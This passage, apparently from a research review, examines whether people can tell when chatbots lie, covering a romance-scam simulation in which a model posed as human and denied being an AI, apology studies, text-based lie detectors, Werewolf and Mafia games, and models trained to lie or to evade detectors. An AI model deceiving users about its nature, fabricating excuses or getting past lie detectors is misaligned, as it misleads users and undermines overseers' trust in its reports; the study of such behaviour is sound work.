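The experiment used models from 2024, and warmth doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Developers can train a model to be warm and also reward it for correcting users, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

### A week with a model posing as a friend

The effect of friendliness is harder to study over a longer period, because people need time to form an attachment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the stage of a romance scam in which the scammer builds trust before asking for money. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was a person from the first author's university with six hours of training, and the other was an agent run mainly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's software added typos, delayed its replies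 and sent a friendly message after long silences. The conversations stayed platonic.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of participants (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Participants also trusted the model more overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest in emotional trust. One participant described the model as a very good listener.

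Participants trusted the model more than the human partners even though it was lying about what it was, but with so few people, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The model and the human partners also recommended different apps, and the humans chatted as part of their regular jobs, so they may have been less attentive than a model that had no other tasks.

Asking the model directly didn't help. One participant became suspicious because the replies were so nice and caring, and asked if it was using AI, but believed its story about typing between work projects. In a separate test, the researchers gave three models the same kind of instructions and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

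Yet when Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that you knew something all along. Hindsight bias could explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards, but it doesn't explain why so many participants chose correctly, because guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers. By the formula for pairs, 20 out of 22 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9, so the conversations must have contained useful signs.

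Levine's truth-default theory offers a better explanation. During the week, participants had no particular reason to ask whether a friendly partner was a machine. The reveal gave them a reason and also made the task much easier, because they only had to choose which of two partners was the model. Their high score doesn't mean that they could have spotted the model's other lies.

The model sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again. Even these glaring mistakes didn't expose it at the time, and people readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today."

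### What apologies do to trust

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists five things an apology can include besides an expression of regret: an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer to repair the damage, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Much of the research on which of these restore trust after a machine makes a mistake has used robots.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarizes research on robots which found that an apology that accepts blame can restore trust better than a denial, and that a denial can be worse than no response. The benefits shrink as mistakes accumulate. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then apologized, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to be trustworthy. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored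 trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which trust fell further when a robot broke a promise to improve than when it had made no response to its first failure.

In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, apologies repaired trust better among people who thought the robot had conscious experience, possibly because the robot seemed more sincere to them. Denials did too. If perceived sincerity explains both results, it made these people more receptive to whichever account the robot gave, without helping them judge whether the account was true.

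The review *AI Apology* (2024) describes an experiment with a system that had lied to people. Of the responses that admitted the lie, only an apology with an explanation did better than not admitting it. If this holds for chatbots, training them for approval would do little to encourage plain confessions.

Experiments with software give mixed results. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* tested a "social account", a category that includes apologies and explanations, after a mistake by a system described as either an AI or an algorithm, and found no detectable difference in trust (p = 0.89). In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) tested responses to failures by AI doctors with 512 people. Participants reported more recovery of trust when the AI doctor took the blame than when it blamed something else, and more when it offered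 emotional support than when it offered information.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read scripted conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and chose between pairs of apologies. Some apologies only said sorry, some added an explanation, and some expressed concern for the user. People generally preferred explanations, but favored concern after a sexist career suggestion and had no clear preference after a made-up citation. They were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after a made-up citation than after an ordinary factual error. Every apology came with a successful correction, and no one saw a correction without an apology, so the study can't separate the effect of the apology from that of the correction.

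Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested something close to an apology. 120 people made small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which then gave them false health advice. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected it. All three corrections reduced the false belief about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with about 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere. Some described the self-correction as a sign of honesty.

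Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction protects a chatbot's credibility. But no group saw the error without a correction, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from self-correction raising Drew's credibility and how much from outside corrections lowering it. The researchers had also planned both the mistake and the correction, so although Drew's self-correction impressed people, it was no evidence that Drew would catch its next mistake.

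None of these three experiments on generative AI compares an apology with no apology and then measures how much people rely on the chatbot's next answer, so the effect of an apology on later reliance is unclear.

### What an apology predicts

An apology, like a hedge, is a useful sign of error only if it is more common with wrong answers than with right ones. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) describes a test by Pütz and Esposito in which ChatGPT wrongly said that 9791 is not a prime number. When asked if it was sure, it apologized and gave the right answer. When asked if it was now sure, it apologized again and returned to the wrong one. ChatGPT claimed in both apologies that it had looked at the question again, so their wording didn't show which answer to believe.

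The user hadn't given any argument either time. A model that is usually right can do more harm than good by responding to doubt this way. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, and the chatbot apologizes and reverses itself on 80% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones.

| | Apologizes and reverses | Keeps its answer | Total |
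|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| First answer right | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

When questioned, the chatbot is twice as likely to apologize after a wrong answer as after a right one, but in 82% of its apologies it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The questioning lowers its accuracy from 90% to 62%.

Models don't always concede so easily. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models conceded over a hundred times as often when they had to defend a false answer as when the answer was true. The exact ratio is unreliable because the models conceded a true answer only once, but a concession from one of these models was strong evidence that its answer was false.

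The contrast may come from the instructions. Jones and colleagues told their models to argue for an answer, so giving in to a weak objection would have gone against their instructions. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, and training for approval may reward it for agreeing with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues found that both the original models and the warm ones made more errors when the user stated a wrong belief. But the user stated that belief before the model answered, so the result doesn't show how often models abandon a right answer when someone objects.

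A language model can also apologize for an error and then make another. Erdal searched about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for cases where a user pointed out an error and the problem continued, and selected 24 for study. In one, a user asked for the driver page for an Acer laptop. ChatGPT gave a wrong link, apologized, and gave another wrong link. In its next apology, it suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked". According to Erdal, ChatGPT had never checked anything, so this explanation was itself fabricated. The 24 conversations are not evidence of how often an apology is followed by another error, because Erdal chose only cases in which the problem continued.

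A model's explanation of its mistake may sound candid without being informative. In the scripts by Ashktorab and colleagues, the chatbot explains a made-up citation by saying that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without verifying them, then offers another citation. The explanation applies equally to the new citation, so it gives the user no reason to trust that citation more than the first. The user in the script nevertheless replies that the new citation sounds right.

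An apology is more useful when it identifies the error in a way the reader can check. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a kettle switches itself off when it boils dry, and the customer questions this. The chatbot could reply "I'm so sorry for the confusion" whether its first answer was right or wrong. If it instead replies "I said it switches itself off, but the product sheet lists no cut-off", the customer knows which statement to discard and can confirm the correction on the product sheet.

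None of these studies measures whether models that identify their errors are less likely to repeat them than models that only express regret. A user can still ask for something to check. If a chatbot apologizes and says that 9791 isn't prime after all, the user can ask for two smaller whole numbers whose product is 9791. No such pair exists, so multiplying any two numbers the chatbot offers will show that its new claim is wrong.

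## Whether lying leaves stable marks in a model's text

A hedge, a friendly tone or an apology can accompany a true answer as easily as a false one. Lying might still leave subtler marks in a model's prose that readers could learn to spot. This depends on four premises:

1. Lying changes how a model writes, and not only which facts it states.
2. The change is similar across models and situations.
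3. Training doesn't remove it.
4. Readers can learn to recognize it.

A developer could do without the second premise by collecting labelled lies from one model and building a detector for that model alone, but someone reading an unfamiliar chatbot's answer needs all four premises to hold.

### Whether lying changes the text

The clearest evidence that lying leaves stable marks in a model's text comes from short factual answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used replies from four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right.

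The researchers trained small detectors on up to 3,000 of these exchanges, labelled as honest or lying. Some detectors received only a compressed count of the words in the question and in the reply, so they couldn't follow an argument or look anything up. Their AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher lie score than a randomly chosen honest reply, and guessing gives 0.5. These detectors scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. By the formula for pairs, that is a d′ of 1.1 to 1.9, far above the figure of about 0.2 that people achieve with human liars.

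It's less clear that the detectors had found signs of insincerity. When one model had to be truthful about whether Bishkek is a city, it confirmed that it is and added that it is the capital of Kyrgyzstan. When the model had to deceive, it answered that "Bishkek is actually a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". Correcting a statement takes different words from confirming one, and a model that sincerely believed Bishkek was a cuisine would use the same words.

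*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) separates deception from false content by using arguments that people wrote for or against their own beliefs, so a deceptive argument can be factually accurate. Classifiers that had done well on other collections performed near chance on this one, and the usual linguistic signs of deception no longer correlated with it. Models may differ from people here, but the result suggests that a supposed lie detector may detect only false or invented content.

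### Wolves, villagers and mafia

Games give models a reason to mislead over a longer conversation. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (November 2026), Cui, Yang and colleagues analysed 5,404 public speeches from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. They mainly compared 1,394 speeches by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They left out roles with special powers, such as the seer, because these players have different things to talk about.

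Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and more words expressing uncertainty, but each difference was less than one extra dictionary match per thousand words. A randomly chosen wolf speech outscored a randomly chosen villager speech on certainty 52% of the time and on uncertainty 51% of the time, counting ties as half. The platform cuts speeches off at 240 characters, so nobody could notice a difference this small in a single speech.

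Wolves also seemed to use more emotionally intense language, but the difference practically vanished when Cui and colleagues removed one word, "tai" ("too"), from their list of 13 expressions. "Too" can be part of an argument and reveal little about emotion, as when a wolf calls two matching reports too much of a coincidence or a villager calls someone's vote too absurd.

Human raters found larger differences. Three people who didn't know the speakers' roles scored 392 speeches from 0 to 3 on several features. Wolves scored 0.42 points higher than villagers on excessive defensive explanation and 0.32 points higher on presenting themselves as trustworthy. The two groups scored about the same on making confident claims with little basis.

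Cui and colleagues compared roles without checking whether any statement was true, so these results don't show how lies differ from truths. The wolves' text may include true statements and the villagers' text mistaken ones. Wolves also know who their teammates are and want different players voted out, which could change what they talk about even if they never lied. The researchers' classifiers separated wolves from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but they also separated villagers from the special roles on the villagers' own side with 90% accuracy, which shows how much a role matters.

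A second part of the study held the conversation fixed. Six models wrote a speech for the same point in a game, once as a villager and once as a wolf trying to talk like a villager. As in the real games, the wolf versions contained more words of certainty. Differences in what other players had said can't explain this result, but only the wolf versions were written under an instruction to imitate someone, and that instruction might have caused the effect.

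In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) asked whether models hide a deceptive role better than people do. They ran 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o and took 28 human games from an existing collection. GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts, with the roles removed, and predicted which two players were mafia. It made several predictions for each game, each based on the transcript up to the end of a different in-game day.

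| | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia player | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that models blend in better than humans and so deceive more effectively. But the six-point gap in the first row could easily be chance, even if each reading of a game counts as a separate game. They also describe the pattern as consistent across days, but it reverses on the fourth day. By then, GPT-4 Turbo had found at least one mafia player in seven of nine model games and five of eight human games.

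The transcripts of games between models were also much longer, averaging about 29,500 words compared with about 430 for games between people. The extra text could have given GPT-4 Turbo more clues or made the useful ones harder to find. Its explanations cited votes and accusations as well as wording, and the study counts everything a mafia player says as a lie. The study therefore doesn't establish whether models leave fewer marks than people when they lie.

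### Whether the marks carry over

The Werewolf data suggest that word patterns differ a lot between models. Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one model's wolf and villager speeches, then applied it to the other models. It was right 95.9% of the time on the model it was trained on and 52.7% on the others, where always guessing "wolf" would have scored about 51%. The first figure is inflated because it comes from the same speeches used in training, but the classifier still transferred poorly to the other models.

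Changing the topic of the questions can reduce a detector's performance more than changing the model. In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) trained classifiers to judge from style alone whether answers by GPT-3 models were truthful. Performance fell by about 5% when the classifiers were applied to a model of a different size, but by more than 50% when they were applied to a different set of questions. These models are very old, and the study tested whether answers were true rather than whether the model was lying, but newer lie detectors have a similar problem.

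Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked each model the same question neutrally and then under pressure, and had GPT-5 review the contradictions between the two answers. They then trained Google's Gemma 3 27B to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, using half the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing.

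The table compares its results with those of Goyal and colleagues' text-only detectors. The d′ values come from the formula for pairs.

| Detector | AUROC on familiar kinds of lie | d′ | AUROC on new kinds | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, word counts | 0.78–0.91 | 1.1–1.9 | 0.41–0.73 | −0.3 to 0.85 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.7–0.95 |

The trained version of Gemma was barely better at detecting new kinds of lie than the original model with a suitable prompt. A detector trained on models that denied having one ability worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, but one trained on factual lies didn't work on role play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors had learned the surface features of each situation.

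A simpler explanation for some of Goyal and colleagues' lowest scores is that the text had no room for any marks. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question while announcing plans to build a weapon, and the model replied with only a letter, such as "D", that differed from its normal answer. In another, a model that knew the answer to a dangerous question wrote that it didn't know, but an honest model that didn't know could have written the same sentence.

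The longer replies give a fairer estimate. In Goyal and colleagues' third test, models made false claims about their own character, such as calling themselves selfish, and the text-only detectors scored between 0.65 and 0.73. Together with Gemma's scores on new kinds of lie, this suggests a d′ of roughly 0.5 to 1 for lies that a detector hasn't been trained on. In the middle of that range, a judge who favors neither answer would flag about 65% of lies and 35% of truths. If 5% of all statements were lies, about 9% of the flagged statements would be lies.

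This estimate could be too low, because a better detector might find patterns that these ones missed. It could also be too high, because some of the signal probably comes from the content being false, and Hopkins and colleagues included the system prompt, which an ordinary reader wouldn't see, in some of their prompts.

One of their results looks much better, with Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 without any special training. But a system prompt can reveal the lie, as in the chess test, where the prompt included a threat to delete the model if it played too well. A large model also contains many of the facts in question, so it can recognize a false answer without relying on its style. The other high score in recent work, 82% balanced accuracy on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, came from a judge that also read the models' private reasoning.

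Ordinary readers can't use methods that examine a model's activations, and these methods aren't dependable yet. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that each of eight earlier methods of this kind failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations.

### Why an honest manner is cheap

Even a mark that reliably accompanies lying today could disappear. Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence applied to job applicants in the 1970s, explains when a signal can be trusted. In his example, an employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find degrees easier to get.

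Suppose being believed is worth *b* to a speaker, and a certain manner costs an honest speaker *h* and a liar *l*. The manner separates the two if

h < b < l

Only honest speakers then gain by adopting it. If both costs are lower than *b*, liars adopt it too, so it becomes equally common in lies and truths and has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A detailed alibi is hard for a human liar to produce, but a language model can use a calm, precise tone as easily in a false answer as in a true one. The people who run a model can ask for any tone in the prompt, and training for approval reinforces whatever tone raters like, even though the model doesn't weigh effort against reward as a job applicant does.

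The argument covers only features that someone can control. Lying might also leave involuntary traces, as nervousness supposedly does in people. RogueAI's guilty chatbot hedged more, but probably because of its instructions. A different prompt could have asked for plain denials.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested how easily rewording can remove such traces. They used a classifier that was 78% accurate at telling true from deceptive stories written by people, and kept only the stories it classified correctly and confidently. People and a model, Llama 3.3, then had up to ten attempts to reword each story so that the classifier's label changed, and saw the label after every attempt.

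| | Lies reworded to pass as true | Truths reworded to pass as lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 91% | 4% |
| People | 53% | 52% |

Llama's versions fitted a summary of the original story about as well as the original did, so the style had changed but the content mostly hadn't. Its failure in the other direction suggests that it wasn't using an understanding of how lies read. Pfründer and colleagues think it made generic changes that make the classifier more likely to rate a text as truthful. A person could therefore hide the signs of a lie by asking a model to tidy up the wording. The study didn't test human readers or lies that a model had invented.

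Training would also be more likely to remove the marks if readers got better at spotting them. If raters learned that lying models over-explain, they would approve fewer long defensive answers, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. It might also lie less, if the raters caught enough of its lies. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied these two outcomes by using a lie detector to help label the answers used to train a model. As the title indicates, the model could become more honest or learn to get past the detector.

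*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that deception fell only when the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from existing answers rather than its own latest ones, and training strongly penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior. Human raters probably don't meet the first condition, because people catch few lies from text.

### Whether honesty training could expose lies

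But a lie will stand out if the model's honest answers follow a regular pattern that its lies can't easily copy. Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes the product sheet in 95% of its honest answers but only 20% of its lies. A missing quotation is then 16 times as common in lies as in honest answers. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are lies, an answer without a quotation has about a 46% chance of being one.

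This works only if false quotations are risky, for example because the customer can open the sheet. If nobody checks, the chatbot can make up a quotation as easily as copy a real one. The quotations in Khan and colleagues' consultancies were also useful because they were verified.

Research on honesty training mostly shows that it makes models give more true answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen models whose developer had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models usually gave false or evasive answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they evidently had the information. Training them further on honest answers about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to increase truthful answers, but no method tested eliminated false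 ones.

The researchers measured how many facts the answers stated or contradicted, which doesn't show whether the remaining falsehoods were easier to recognize. They found that a censored model could classify its own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model could. Again, it might have done this by comparing the answers with information it had learned, and a reader without that information would have to judge from the prose alone.

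### Whether readers can learn the marks

Most experiments with people don't test this, because they give participants too little practice or give them something other than prose to learn from, such as Khan and colleagues' verified quotations or the confidence numbers in Li and Steyvers's experiment.

In a rough test of learning in the Werewolf study, five models judged whether a model's speech came from a wolf or a villager, with equal numbers of each. Without examples, they were right 52.9% to 60.8% of the time. After seeing two wolf and two villager speeches by the same speaker model, they were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time. Adding more examples didn't consistently help.

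For one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the results are detailed enough to separate sensitivity from suspicion.

| Examples of each role | Wolves called wolves | Villagers called wolves | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% | 5.4% | 54.6% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 41.2% | 19.6% | 60.8% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 40.0% | 14.2% | 62.9% | 0.82 |

With two examples of each, it mainly accused more often, and its sensitivity barely changed. Even the larger rise in sensitivity with five examples could be partly chance. Practice could likewise make people more suspicious without making them better at telling lies from truth.

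Goyal and colleagues' detectors show how much feedback a learner may need. The text-only detectors had an average AUROC of 0.70 when trained on 100 labelled exchanges and 0.86 when trained on 3,000. People might learn faster than a small network that starts with no knowledge of language. But users rarely get such feedback, and what they learn about one kind of lie might not apply to another.

People might detect lies better if they rated only one feature of a text, as they did when Verschuere and colleagues had them rate only the detail in human alibis. Cui and colleagues' raters agreed closely on how much a speech over-explained, so rating that alone might help in Werewolf. However, a villager under attack also has good reason to over-explain.

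### Asking again from a fresh start

A reader can ask a chatbot the same question in several new conversations, with any memory feature turned off, and compare the answers. The model answers each time without any memory of its earlier answers, whereas a human witness remembers what they said and can repeat it.

Comparing answers from several copies of a model is most useful against fabricated answers. Suppose a customer asks three copies of a shop's chatbot at what temperature a kettle's sensor cuts the power. If the chatbot has no product sheet and makes up one of ten equally likely temperatures, all three answers will match only 1% of the time. Now suppose the chatbot has the sheet and the customer asks whether the kettle switches itself off. An honest chatbot might give the right answer 98% of the time, and one told to lie might give the false answer 95% of the time, so the three copies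 would usually agree in both cases.

| Chatbot | Chance that three answers match |
|---|---|
| Honest, with the product sheet | 94% |
| Lying on instructions | 86% |
| Making up a temperature | 1% |

Three matching answers are strong evidence against this sort of fabrication, but they are almost no evidence of sincerity, because they are only 1.1 times as likely from the honest chatbot as from the lying one. The copies can tell the same lie without conferring because they have the same instructions and training, whereas three human suspects who told the same false story separately would have had to agree on it beforehand.

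Taking a majority vote among a model's answers can favor the lie. Casademunt and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and counted the model as lying about a fact if more answers contradicted it than stated it. If eight answers deny that the authorities bulldozed Uyghur cemeteries and two say they did, the two are correct. A reader can see from the disagreement that something is wrong, but needs outside knowledge to know which answers to believe.

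Inconsistency doesn't prove that a model lied. Role play can change what a model treats as true, and an unsure model may give different answers at random. Hopkins and colleagues found that many apparent cases of a model changing its answer to please a user were probably random variation. Their GPT-5 review changed about a quarter of the original labels.

Detectors that ask follow-up questions in the same conversation have similar limits. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes one that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in its answers. It worked on models and kinds of lie that it hadn't been trained on. Cooney and colleagues tested a version with 50 yes-or-no questions, using the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". Its balanced accuracy was 85% on ordinary models prompted to lie, but 50%, the same as guessing, on models trained to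 lie.

Those trained models show how a consistent lie can go undetected. If someone asked ten fresh copies of the model that secretly treats every user as female whether it does so, all ten would probably deny it, because the training affects every copy. Asking for a French translation, as in the bakery example, can expose the contradiction.

Changing the task in this way is a better test than repeating the question. In new tasks where gender was relevant, Cooney and colleagues' two generations of models acted on the hidden belief in 60% and 78% of cases on average. Those figures include cases where the belief appeared only in the private reasoning, so a user would see fewer. The user also has to guess what the model might be hiding. A customer who doubts what a chatbot says about a kettle's cut-off could ask a fresh copy to write safety instructions from the product sheet, and check whether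 they warn against letting the kettle boil dry. If the chatbot has been told to lie in that task too, the safety instructions will leave out the warning and agree with the first answer.
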